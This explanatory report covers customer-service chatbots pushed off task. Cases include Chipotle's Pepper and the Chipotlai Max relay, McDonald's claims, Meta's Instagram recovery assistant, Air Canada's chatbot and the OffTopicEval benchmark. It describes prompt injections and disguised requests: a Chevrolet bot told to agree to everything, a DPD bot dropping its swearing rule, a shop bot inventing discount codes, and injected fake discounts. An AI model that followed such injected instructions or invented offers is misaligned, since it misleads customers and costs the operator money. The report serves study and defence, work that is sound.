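In April 2026, posts on LinkedIn, Instagram and X claimed that McDonald's customer service assistant would debug Python code. One told readers to stop paying $20 a month for Claude because "McDonald's AI is FREE". According to Fast Company, the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof. X's trending page carried a summary by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. According to that summary, users had tested the assistant and the story had drawn 1.6 million views. The summary was a language model's retelling of the posts, though it would have looked like a second source to anyone scrolling past.

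A person familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit, and that the screenshots and videos were believed to be fraudulent. The source is anonymous and probably close to the company, so this isn't proof. But the evidence for the exploit is one recycled image, and nobody has reported replicating it, so the claim should count as unsupported and probably false.

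The joke about the $20 subscription was also more than two years old. The Deep Dive reports that a Threads user made it about the Chevrolet chatbot in December 2023, when ChatGPT's paid version cost $20 a month. Since then, anyone with an image editor could have faked a version for another brand.

### Chipotle: a denial and a coding tool

The American burrito chain Chipotle has a chatbot called Pepper that answers customers' questions. In March 2026, an image spread that appeared to show Pepper solving a programming problem. CX Foundation treated the image as genuine in an article on 24 March and wrote that Chipotle had since stopped such conversations, without saying how it knew. The article relied on a LinkedIn post by the chief executive of Docket, and it also recommends Docket's product for testing customer service agents. His commercial interest in the subject is a reason to want a second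 source, but not a sign that he altered anything.

Chipotle's external communications manager, Sally Evans, told CIO that "the viral post was Photoshopped" and that Pepper did not use generative AI and could not code. She did not answer when the reporter asked what Pepper did use and why the company thought the image was fake. The apparent original poster did not reply to the reporter's messages either.

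Two developers then published software that supposedly depended on Pepper's ability to code. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, from 4 June 2026, focuses largely on them. Maksim Soltan worked out how Chipotle's chat window communicates with its server and wrote a program to do the same, so that other software could use Pepper as its language model. He called this "free inference via fast food". His work inspired Rob Dezendorf to modify OpenCode, an open-source tool in which a model writes code for a programmer. Dezendorf made Pepper the default model and named his version Chipotlai Max. If it worked as described, programmers could use the tool and Chipotle would pay for the answers.

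Vercel's *Protecting against token theft* likewise describes Chipotlai Max as a working relay between Pepper and ordinary coding software. Vercel, a web hosting company that sells a product that blocks this kind of traffic, does not report testing Chipotlai Max, and neither does Gizmodo. The several accounts of Chipotlai Max therefore all seem to originate with the people who made it.

The reports also disagree on whether the access still worked. Gizmodo reports that Chipotle quickly changed its product to cut off this kind of access, but does not attribute this to Chipotle. A day later, *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) quoted a statement on the project's own page that Pepper was "still live". The page may have been out of date.

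The coverage combines two separate claims, that the developers connected to Pepper and that Pepper could write code. A program can exchange messages with almost any public chat window, including one that can only give opening hours. If Chipotle did change its product in response, that would support the claim of a connection but would be little evidence that Pepper could write code. Chipotle's denial and the developers' account could therefore both be partly true.

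Knowing what software Pepper runs on would help settle the question. According to Gizmodo and the project's page, it runs on Amelia, a conversation system from IPsoft, and the project adds that this is neither Claude nor GPT. Pepper dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. A chatbot of that generation typically works out which of a set of topics a customer means and gives a prepared answer. A system like that can't write a new program on request. But a supplier can add a language model to an older product, and none of the articles establishes whether anyone had done so here.

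Earlier descriptions of Pepper give little information about the technology behind it. TechTarget says it uses natural language processing, which could describe either a 2020 chatbot or the newest Claude. Fortune's *How Chipotle uses the cloud to stay on top of mobile app demand* (2025) cites Pepper as an example of how Chipotle deploys AI, which is just as vague.

It is still unclear whether the March image was genuine, whether Pepper used a generative model that spring, and whether Chipotlai Max ever returned useful code. An independent tester could have settled the last two questions by recording a session before Chipotle made any changes. Chipotle could still settle the question about Pepper by naming the technology it used that spring. Because the company hasn't done so, a flat denial is less persuasive.

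Chipotle had not sued by early June. Lawyers whom Gizmodo consulted thought it highly unlikely that using a free public chatbot in this way broke the federal anti-hacking law. One of them, Joseph DeMarco, compared it to taking too many cheese samples at Costco. A law professor, Yafit Lev-Aritz, saw more risk in Dezendorf's published invitation to do the same to other companies' chatbots, because it could establish intent.

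### Plain requests and persuasion

The confirmed cases differ in how hard users had to work and in how much people outside the company know about the repair.

| Case | What the user obtained | What it took | Best evidence | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet, 2023 | Python code | A plain request | Named user; supplier's confirmation | Supplier removed the chatbot from the dealer's site |
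| Chevrolet, 2023 | Agreement to sell a Tahoe for $1 | Instructions to agree to everything, then the offer | Screenshots; supplier had the logs and confirmed the pranks | Same |
| DPD, 2024 | A joke and a poem mocking the company | Plain requests | Company statement | Company disabled the AI element, then updated it |
| DPD, 2024 | Swearing | A request to break a stated rule | Company statement; screenshots | Same |
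| Amazon, 2026 | Code and recipes | Apparently plain requests; some users report persuasion | Replication by CIO; an analyst's example | None reported |
| Gap | Answers on sex toys and Nazi Germany | Unknown | Supplier's confirmation | Supplier corrected the guardrail settings |

In most of these cases, the user simply asked for what they wanted. News coverage tends to call all of them jailbreaks, as CX Foundation does with both Chipotle and DPD, which makes them sound like the work of skilled attackers. White's request for a Python script would have been ordinary in ChatGPT, and it contained nothing that a manipulation detector could have flagged.

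Bakke's exchange was a direct prompt injection, like the fake notice about discounts at the shoe shop. Even a perfect off-topic filter might have let him through, because asking a car dealer's chatbot for a Tahoe is on topic. DPD's swearing falls somewhere between prompt injection and off-topic use, because the chatbot had a rule against swearing, could state it, and dropped it on request.

The companies fixed their chatbots quickly, which suggests that stricter settings were available all along. Fullpath's chatbots were refusing unrelated questions within about a day, and Sierra says it only had to correct a configuration. But Fullpath, Sierra and DPD haven't publicly explained what they changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the fix was a better system prompt, a filter or a different model. The reports also don't mention whether the repaired chatbots began refusing customers' legitimate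 questions, and a chatbot that refused everything would have passed The Autopian's test too.

### Why public cases cannot give a failure rate

It is tempting to read a list of incidents as a measure of how often embedded features fail. The list depends on three quantities, and the public sees none of them. Let *N* be the number of times people try to take a feature off task, *p* the share of attempts that succeed, and *s* the share of successes that someone posts. The number of public cases is then roughly

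*N* × *p* × *s*.

The number of screenshots on social media doesn't show how reliable a feature is. Suppose users try 1,000 times to make one feature misbehave, succeed half the time, and post 4% of the successes. That produces 20 screenshots. If users try 100,000 times with another feature, succeed 1% of the time, and post 2% of the successes, they also produce 20, even though the first feature misbehaves 50 times as often per attempt.

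A crowd makes matters worse. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ,

which is about 95% for 300 attempts. People who spend hours on a chatbot, as Horwitz described, will eventually get something to post even from one that is fairly well confined. Real attempts aren't independent, because users copy whatever worked for someone else. That pushes the number of successes up once the first screenshot is out.

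The share that people post, *s*, also varies with how funny the result is. People will share a poem by a delivery company's chatbot about its own uselessness, but not a marathon plan or a tidied-up spreadsheet formula, although the company pays for those too. The operator may not notice them either. Nik Kale, a member of the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, told CIO that such use doesn't show up in reports of unusual costs, because the system counts it as one more customer conversation. Fullpath's alarm was for unusual traffic, and it reached Horwitz on the Sunday, after the screenshots had spread. A single request for a Python script on the Saturday probably wouldn't have set it off.

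The public record leaves out quiet failures and also includes some that never happened. Restaurant Business' *For restaurants, 'fake news' is becoming a real problem* describes invented stories as a routine nuisance for restaurant chains. A month before the Pepper image, a popular account on X falsely claimed that a recording had caught Chipotle's chief executive saying he would raise prices because many customers were well off. Users reshared the post 12,000 times, and national news outlets ran critical headlines. Readers who already half believe that companies are careless with chatbots have little reason to check whether a picture of a chatbot writing code is real.

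A genuine screenshot can also mislead if the user crops out the earlier messages, because an answer that took an hour of persuasion then looks spontaneous. If Bakke had posted only the last exchange, the chatbot would have seemed to give away cars to anyone who asked. If a journalist can't reproduce an answer a day later, that is little evidence against the report, because the company may have fixed the feature by then.

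Collections of incidents also include cases in which no user reached a general-purpose model and put it to other work. CX Foundation's list includes Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, which in February 2026 began talking about its mother unprompted. Woolworths traced this to lines its staff had written to make Olive more personable. The list also includes Virgin Money's chatbot, which in 2025 objected to a customer's use of the word "virgin". That looks like an overzealous filter, which is close to the opposite of a chatbot that will do anything.

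Sierra's account, which reports one failure among more than a dozen clients, comes closest to giving a failure rate. But it counts clients rather than attempts, covers one attacker over about a week, and leaves out any failure that Sierra didn't detect and nobody posted. Someone could estimate the rate by reading a random sample of conversations from the operators' logs and marking the out-of-scope requests and the answers to them. Business Insider saw some of Fullpath's logs but did not publish a count.

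## What harm follows when users reach the model directly?

No operator has published a failure rate, and such a rate would not show how much harm each failure does. If the shoe shop's chat writes a letter to a landlord, the shop loses a cent or two. In spring 2026, Meta's support system sent password reset links to the wrong people, who took over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts. Answers that embarrass the company and false statements that customers act on fall between these extremes.

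### What an unrelated answer costs

Nik Kale told CIO that a normal support exchange takes 200 to 300 tokens, while a request for a short Python program easily takes more than 2,000 and costs roughly ten times as much. This is one expert's rough estimate, and it seems to count only the question and the reply, not the system prompt, which is the same length whatever the shopper asks.

Including the system prompt narrows the gap. Suppose the provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which are round numbers and not any provider's list price. The system prompt is 1,000 tokens long, as before, and the question is 50 tokens.

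| | Support question | Coding request |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1,050 tokens, $0.0021 | 1,050 tokens, $0.0021 |
| Output | 200 tokens, $0.0020 | 2,000 tokens, $0.0200 |
| Total | $0.0041 | $0.0221 |

The coding request costs 5.4 times as much as the support question. Without the system prompt, it would cost 9.6 times as much, which is close to Kale's figure. Adding retrieved passages would narrow the gap further.

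If a share *f* of all exchanges is unrelated to the shop, and each of those costs *m* times as much as an ordinary one, their share of the bill is

*fm* ÷ (1 − *f* + *fm*).

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CIO that 5% to 8% of traffic could account for a quarter or more of what a company spends on inference. With *m* = 5.4, the formula gives 22% and 32%, so his arithmetic is about right. But neither he nor Kale, who also used 5%, offered evidence that so much of any company's traffic is unrelated. The amounts are also small. A shop with 100,000 exchanges a month, 5% of them coding requests, would pay about $500 instead of $410.

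Other analysts doubted the problem was serious. Nader Henein of Gartner said most large organisations either pay a flat rate or run their models themselves, so he did not expect it to "break the bank". Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asked why anyone would use a support chat for this when ChatGPT has free accounts. Kale replied that free accounts soon run into limits, while companies' chatbots have no rate limit and use far more capable models. That may be true of some sites, but a company can limit its chat or rent a small model. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026) suggests the best response may be to ignore the freeloaders and focus on serving customers.

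That is reasonable advice for curious individuals. It suits a small site with a prepaid account less well, because the chat stops working for everyone once the credit runs out. This had happened to some of the chatbots that Kaya and colleagues visited, although nobody knows whether unrelated requests contributed.

### Software that sends requests all day

A curious shopper asks for a program or two and leaves, but software can send requests all night, and they can be much longer. Suppose someone connects a coding tool to the shoe shop's chat and it sends one request every ten seconds. Coding tools attach files and earlier messages, so each request might contain 20,000 input tokens and produce 1,000 output tokens. At the prices above, each request would cost $0.05, and the 8,640 requests in a day would cost $432, or about $13,000 a month. About 19,500 shoppers would each have to ask for one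 Python program to cost the shop as much in a day.

Direct access to the model can be expensive for a site that doesn't limit message length, request rates or spending. Security specialists call it a "denial of wallet" attack when someone runs up the bill on purpose. A user who only wants free answers causes the same loss.

The maker of Chipotlai Max claimed to have built such a connection to a restaurant's chatbot. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, for similar projects that turn free access meant for a product's own web page or app into an API, an interface that other programs can use. To count, a project had to get free inference from the product, offer its own interface, and pass requests and answers between the two.

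The researchers examined 100 repositories (published code projects) by hand and found that 76 qualified. They used the features of those 76 to plan a wider search, which returned 5,181 distinct repositories. They removed 149 that contained only lists or tutorials and found that 1,216 of the rest had a suitable interface. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then traced where each project sent its requests and kept the 767 that passed them to a model and returned the answer. Of these, 510 used free access. The researchers checked them all by hand and confirmed 507. After merging these with the first 76 and removing duplicates, they had 513 projects with 1,588 inference paths, or routes through the code from an incoming request to a model and back.

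They also checked a random sample of 100 repositories that the wider search had rejected and found that two qualified. If 2% of all the roughly 4,500 rejected repositories qualified, the search missed about 90 projects, but two cases are too few for a firm estimate.

Of the 513 repositories, 93.0% dated from 2026. Programmers created 41 in July, 78 in August and 91 in September. But many of these were copies or soon abandoned. The researchers found 90 repositories that shared parts of their history with others, and one contained every change recorded in another. They followed 199 projects for three full months after the month of creation, and 110 had no further changes. The median project had one star, GitHub's equivalent of a like, while ten projects had 89.0% of all stars. A search late in 2026 would also miss older projects that their owners or GitHub had already deleted, which makes the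 field look younger than it is.

On 83.2% of the paths, the software sent requests directly to the product's server, imitating the messages that the product's own web page or app would send. Another 228 paths went through a browser and 38 through the product's own client program. Software that sends direct requests never uses the chat window, so if a support chat's page limits messages to 500 characters but the server doesn't check, the limit has no effect. On 304 paths, or 19.1%, the software could choose or switch between several accounts, and so draw on more than one free allowance.

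The 513 projects drew on 64 services, and the researchers could read the terms of 62. Of these, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved. Including conditional bans, the terms restricted automated access (57 services), passing the service on to others (50), getting around usage limits (49), account sharing (48), and using several accounts or claiming free allowances repeatedly (35). A provider can close the account of someone who breaks its terms, but the shoe shop can't do this because it lets anyone chat without logging in.

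The study doesn't measure abuse of shop chatbots. Most of the 64 services are AI assistants and coding tools, and just over half of the projects used the web version of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT. The only restaurant support chat on the list is Chipotle's Pepper, which was included because of what a project's source code was written to do. That doesn't show whether Pepper could write programs. The pattern is consistent with St-Maurice's view that people who want free inference have better places to get it. But the researchers searched for phrases such as "free llm api", which would find projects built on well-known assistants more easily than one built on a shoe shop's chatbot.

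A demonstration in Prague showed that people can use a shop's chatbot for tasks unrelated to the shop. Brejlová, in *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* (Czech for "Your company chatbot can work for hackers"), describes how the security researcher Chema Alonso asked an online comic shop's chatbot for code. It refused a plain request but complied when he presented the request as part of choosing a comic. He then showed how someone could offer the chatbot to other users through an API, and used it to get a biscuit recipe and a short science fiction story. Alonso, a vice president at Cloudflare, which sells protection for websites, said the trick works fairly often. His demonstration doesn't show how many people do this.

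### Answers under the company's name

When the DPD chatbot wrote a poem about its own uselessness, people shared it because it came from DPD. Few would have shared the same poem from ChatGPT. Much of the harm from objectionable content therefore comes from the company's name on the chat window.

There is little evidence that such answers have lost companies business. None of the reports on DPD or Gap gives a figure for lost sales or customers. ITPro's *The pros and cons of chatbots for customer service* reasonably warns that rogue chatbots could damage a company's image or even produce malware, but this is a prediction.

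The harm also depends a lot on who receives the answer. Someone who spends an hour getting a chatbot to swear knows they provoked it, and so do most people who see the screenshot. A person who sincerely asks about a dose of mushrooms, as the reporter appeared to when questioning AutoRabit's chatbot, might take the answer seriously. The model provider's safety training is supposed to prevent the worst of these answers, whichever company's site the chatbot is on.

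Sometimes the person harmed has never used the chat. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes a support chatbot that could email people a transcript of a conversation. Because the check on who was writing was weak, a researcher could make the chatbot send a phishing message, meant to trick the recipient into giving something away, from the company's real support address. Seeing that address, the recipient would have no reason to suspect that a stranger had chosen the words.

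### Statements a customer may rely on

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight. The chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt booked, and Air Canada's employees later told him that the airline did not allow applications after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

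The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt did not read that page, according to the law firm Lerners. Business Law Today reports that the tribunal did not hold this against him, because a consumer can't be expected to check one part of a company's website against another.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed a duty of care to people who used its chatbot and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, according to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*. Moffatt claimed $880 and received $650.88 in damages, roughly the difference between the fare he paid and the bereavement fare.

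Air Canada also argued, in the tribunal's paraphrase, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* reports that this argument failed. The airline also relied on its contract with the passenger, but did not produce the relevant terms. A company that produced its terms might do better on that point. The tribunal's passage appears in a message from Daly (2024) in a lawyers' mailing list discussion, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*.

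The case has become a standard warning about chatbots, but it carries little legal weight. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. Hedley (2024), in the same mailing-list discussion (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*), called the case a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially, though he expected many similar cases. Moffatt's conversation with Air Canada's chatbot also took place in the month ChatGPT first appeared, so the chatbot may not have used a language model, though Moffatt got a wrong answer from the airline's own website either way.

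A user who provokes an absurd offer has a much weaker claim than Moffatt had. Under Canadian law, a customer claiming negligent misrepresentation must have reasonably relied on the statement and lost something as a result. Moffatt asked an honest question, got a plausible answer and spent money because of it. Chris Bakke talked the car dealer's chatbot into its one-dollar offer, so he would have trouble showing that he relied on it, and he lost nothing when the dealership ignored it. Courts in common-law countries also tend not to enforce an offer when the buyer knew it was a mistake.

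The Russian sports site Championat retells a story from the unnamed owner of a British online shop. A customer reportedly spent an hour talking to the shop's chatbot about maths and percentages, until it invented a 25% discount code and later raised the discount to 80%. He then placed an £8,000 order and threatened to sue when the owner asked him to cancel. The owner cancelled the order himself. The account is anonymous and second-hand, with no court ruling, so it isn't evidence that a shop must honour such a code. It does show why a shop would want its own software, not the model, to issue discount codes.

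Keeping a chat on topic does little to prevent this kind of harm. Moffatt asked the kind of question an airline's support chat is meant to answer. Someone who asked the same chatbot about income tax and relied on the answer would probably have a weaker claim, because people don't normally expect tax advice from an airline.

### Actions through tools

A wrong answer harms someone only if they read it and act on it, but when the model can call tools, the software may act on its output before anyone reads it.

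Meta introduced an AI support assistant in March 2026. On 31 May, instructions for using it to take over Instagram accounts began to spread on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, describes a video in which an attacker asks the assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address. The assistant sends a code to that address, and the attacker uses it to reset the password. Attackers used this method to put pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House account and that of a senior member of the US Space Force. They also claimed to have taken short account names worth more than half a million dollars.

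Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska dated 5 June, describes the incident, which involved an AI-assisted account recovery system called High Touch Support. People who had lost access to an account could ask the system to email them a password reset link. It was supposed to check that the email address matched the one on the account, but a bug in "a separate code path" kept it from doing so properly, and it sent the link to whatever address the person had given. An intruder could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

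A similar notice in Maine gave a total of 20,225 accounts, and This Week in Security reported that Meta had notified "at least" that many people. However, the true number of accounts broken into could be lower. Meta counted everyone whose password the tool had reset, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* explains that some of these people may have been owners recovering their own accounts. Intruders could have read private messages and contact details, although Meta said it did not know what they had seen.

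The Maine filing dates the incident to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta found the flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). Meta switched the tool off on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled outstanding reset links and made affected users prove who they were. It promised to repair the email check before bringing the tool back.

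Accounts differ on how far the language model was to blame. Krebs on Security wrote that attackers had tricked the assistant, and quoted Ian Goldin, a researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, who compared it to a human employee whom a caller persuades to grant access. Meta maintained in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". Meta had an obvious interest in blaming an ordinary bug, but its explanation fits the video, in which the attacker asks for what the assistant was built to do. The attacker did not have to override an instruction, and a filter for off-topic requests would not have blocked a request to recover an account. A careful human employee might have become suspicious, but a server check that compared two email addresses would have been enough to stop the attack.

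Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty platform Intigriti, found related weaknesses in other companies' support bots and presented his findings at the DEF CON security conference in 2026. Companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report security flaws. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire say the research earned more than $50,000 in bounties within a few weekends.

Many of the flaws concerned identity. Some bots accepted an email as coming from a customer when someone else had sent it, then looked up that customer's data or acted on the account. Others protected an account with a one-time code but counted failed guesses in a way that let an attacker keep trying. In one case, two parts of the system read the same email address differently, so an attacker could log in as himself and receive another person's profile. Bots that read the company's support inbox could also leak login codes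 other services had sent there.

Other findings were indirect prompt injections. In one, a bot's software collected text from the company's website without separating official pages from user comments. A stranger could post a comment about a fake discount, and the bot would later present the discount to customers as real.

The bounties are good evidence that companies took at least some of these reports seriously. They are little help in estimating how common the flaws are, because the write-up names few of the companies and doesn't report how many bots De Ceukelaire tried. The write-up also comes from a business that earns money from bug bounties.

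### Vulnerability or quality defect

If the shoe shop's chat gives a pasta recipe, the shop could treat this as a security vulnerability or as a poor answer. The choice affects who handles the report, how quickly, and whether the person who found it gets paid.

One argument for treating off-topic use of a company's chat as a vulnerability is that the user has got past a restriction the developer set. St-Maurice told CIO that an attacker who gets code from a support chat might wonder what else it will do. The argument against is that the user has gained nothing they weren't entitled to. They have seen no private data and changed no account, and they could have got the recipe from any free assistant. Also, if David C is right that developers can't fully eliminate prompt injection, a company that paid for every new wording that takes its chat off topic would have to keep paying indefinitely.

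OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of software security risks, put prompt injection first in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. The list also includes misinformation, excessive agency (a model with more tools or permissions than its task needs) and unbounded consumption, which includes running up an operator's inference bill. It has no entry for off-topic answers as such. An off-topic recipe obtained by tricking the model would count as a result of prompt injection, but one obtained simply by asking is harder to classify.

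Bug bounty programmes tend to want reports that show harmful consequences. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire write that most security teams would class a chatbot that only emails text the user chose as "informative", meaning worth knowing but not an urgent flaw. The finding becomes much more serious if the sender can also pose as the victim. Google's reward scheme excludes prompt injection, according to the LessWrong post about Google Translate. But showing a harmful consequence doesn't guarantee that a report will be accepted. De Ceukelaire found that hidden text in an email could make the AI assistant in Google's Chrome browser leak a login code when the victim used it to write a reply. Chrome's programme marked that report "Won't Fix", and the write-up gives no reason.

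Intigriti's *AI security and safety* separates security findings from safety findings, such as getting a model past its content rules, and argues that the most valuable reports often combine the two. For instance, a safety bypass might lead to a tool call. Intigriti sells programmes that cover both, but the point is sound, and a case from December 2025 illustrates the overlap. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* describes problems that the security firm Pen Test Partners found in the train operator's chatbot. They included prompt injection, a guardrail bypass, unverified chat IDs and a flaw that let outsiders insert web page code. The last two are familiar web security problems that also occur without a language model. According to Hackread, Eurostar responded by accusing the researchers of blackmail.

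*AI Security*, from the security firm SRLabs, lists three things that prompt injection needs to cause damage: access to private data, untrusted content that reaches the model, and a way to send data out. This is a useful test for data theft, but it leaves out cost and unauthorised actions. Users can run up the operator's bill through a chat that has no private data, and an assistant that issues refunds can lose money without leaking anything.

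The same successful request to the shoe shop's chat could therefore be trivial or serious, depending on what surrounds the model.

| What the chat can do | Worst likely result | Reasonable classification |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from public pages, with limits on use | A pasta recipe for a cent or two | Quality defect |
| Answer from public pages, with no limits on use | Thousands of dollars in inference for someone else's software | Vulnerability in the server |
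| Look up any order for anyone who gives its number | A stranger's name and address | Vulnerability in the order lookup |
| Issue refunds without checking who is asking | Stolen money | Serious vulnerability in the refund tool |

The shop could fix the problems in the last three rows without making the model any better at staying on topic. A tester who gets a recipe from the chat also learns little about which row applies. The recipe shows that the system prompt doesn't reliably keep the model to its task, but Instagram's attackers never needed the model to leave its task. To learn whether the shoe shop has a serious problem, the tester would have to ask the chat for somebody else's order.

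## How well do instructions and training keep a model to one task?

A shop that has secured its order lookup and refund tool may still want its chat to stop handing out pasta recipes. The cheapest way to try is to say so in the system prompt. Prompts for this purpose usually have four parts: a role, the tasks the assistant may do, the tasks it must not do, and a fixed reply for everything else. The shoe shop's could be as short as this:

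> You are the support assistant of an online shoe shop. You help customers with sizes, products, orders, deliveries and returns. You do not give medical or legal advice, and you do not offer discounts. If a customer asks for anything else, reply: "Sorry, I can only help with our shoes and your order."

A model that followed the last line literally would refuse to answer "hello", though the line seems to cover everything. Many ordinary requests are also hard to classify as on or off task.

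| Request | Reason to answer | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Which of your shoes are best for flat feet? | It is about products | It asks for medical advice |
| Write a complaint to the courier who lost my parcel | It is about a delivery | The prompt doesn't mention letters |
| Do these boots go with a navy suit? | The answer may sell the boots | It asks for fashion advice |
| How do I get red wine out of suede? | The suede may be the shop's | Shoe care isn't on the list |
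| My foot is 26.4 cm long. What is that in inches? | It is about sizes | It is a sum |

The shop could add a sentence to the prompt for each of these cases, but it could never cover every possible case. The model decides whatever the prompt leaves open, and it may answer one customer and refuse the next.

A clear rule may only partly keep a model to its task. In *Pizza Chatbot, how deal with a "difficult customer"*, an undated post on a DeepLearning.AI forum, ElBossman describes a pizza-ordering chatbot that told jokes and wrote essays on request. The developer added a rule to keep to the order and answer nothing else. When a user then asked for a joke, the chatbot told one about a tomato before returning to the order. When asked for an essay about trees, it began by agreeing but did not write one. The developer also instructed the model to end the conversation if a customer kept straying,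 but it kept replying. A model replies to every message it receives, so the application's code has to close the chat.

### A test with 21 assistants

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such prompts fail, which one developer's experience can't show. It tested 21 simulated assistants for jobs such as answering bank customers' questions, booking hotels and preparing patients for medical visits. The assistants' system prompts were far longer than the shoe shop's. Besides the four usual parts, the published samples include rules for resisting manipulation, example replies and a closing summary.

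Each assistant received three kinds of question. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 50 in-scope questions for each assistant, and three people checked that they belonged to the assistant's task. Every assistant also got the same 3,351 plain out-of-scope questions, which were short items from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from astronomy to law.

The researchers then had a Llama model rewrite each exam question to suit each assistant. These disguised out-of-scope requests keep the original content but look like part of the assistant's own work, such as choosing a category on a form. The researchers also told the Llama model to include an instruction not to refuse, so the disguised questions test resistance to direct prompt injection too. Including Chinese and Hindi versions, there were 211,113 disguised questions.

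Users get fewer correct answers when they disguise their questions. Five models answered between 81% and 85% of the original questions correctly, but only 67% to 71% after the questions were rewritten for the banking assistant.

Let *A* be the percentage of in-scope questions that the model accepts, *P* the percentage of plain out-of-scope questions it refuses, and *D* the same for disguised ones. The score is the harmonic mean of acceptance and average refusal:

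*R* = (*P* + *D*) ÷ 2

score = 2*AR* ÷ (*A* + *R*)

For GPT-5, *A* is 99.05, *P* is 98.38 and *D* is 63.35. *R* is the average of *P* and *D*, which is 80.865. The score is the harmonic mean of *A* and *R*, or 2 × 99.05 × 80.865 ÷ 179.915 = 89.04. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values, so a model that answers everything or refuses everything scores zero.

These are the English results for ten of the models, with all figures in percent except the score.

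| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain refused | Disguised refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67 | 98.86 | 37.32 | 79.90 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.76 | 97.62 | 92.68 | 77.07 |
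| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.52 | 25.47 | 1.62 | 23.84 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that all the models they evaluated are "highly operationally unsafe". That description fits most of the open models, whose makers publish them for anyone to run. The twelve in the main English results refused, on average, 70% of plain out-of-scope questions and 26% of disguised ones. (The paper's introduction gives a miss rate of only 12% for plain questions, but its results table gives 30%.) The description doesn't fit Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got nearly everything right with only a system prompt. The researchers reply that a high score is necessary but not sufficient, and show ChatGPT and a Claude Opus model answering a coding question that was further disguised using a method they keep secret.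 These two examples show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

Claude 3.5 Haiku had the strangest results, answering 92% of the plain exam questions but refusing 78% of the disguised ones. It may have been reacting to signs of manipulation in the disguised versions rather than to the subject. If so, a shopper who plainly asks for a recipe would get one.

The score also gives acceptance and refusal equal weight, which few shops would do. Suppose a chat receives 950 in-scope requests and 50 plainly out-of-scope ones. At the rates in the table, GPT-4o mini would refuse 335 in-scope requests and answer one out-of-scope request, while Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse one in-scope request and answer 46 out-of-scope ones. GPT-4o mini scores 17 points higher, but if each out-of-scope answer costs a cent or two, most shops would be better off with Haiku. Refusing in-scope requests,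 called over-refusal, can easily do more harm than answering out-of-scope ones.

It is unclear how well these numbers apply to a real shop. The out-of-scope questions are multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology, which people have little reason to ask a bank's assistant. People who use support chats for other purposes want code, letters and recipes, and the test includes none of these. The in-scope questions are also multiple-choice, so GPT-4o mini might accept more genuine customer requests, such as a question about a late parcel, than its 65% acceptance rate suggests. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is of little use for choosing one now.

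### Model size, reasoning and language

A company that rents a small model to save money may give up some control over what the model does. The cheaper models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all scored well below the same companies' flagships. Among the open Qwen-3 models with reasoning off, the smallest two refused fewer than 40% of plain out-of-scope questions and almost none of the disguised ones. The trend is less regular above that size, and the model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 79.28, slightly more than the one with 235 billion.

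Some models can write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. Lei and colleagues report that this makes models worse at keeping to their task, perhaps because a model can reason its way into accepting a disguised question. Across the seven Qwen-3 sizes they tested both ways, the mean score fell from 55 without reasoning to 44 with it. But the score rose from 65.10 to 88.64 for the 30-billion-parameter model, and from 50.92 to 78.74 for the 4-billion one. The paper lists separate reasoning and non-reasoning versions of these two, whereas the other five are single models with a reasoning mode. How Qwen trained each version may therefore matter more than whether it reasons.

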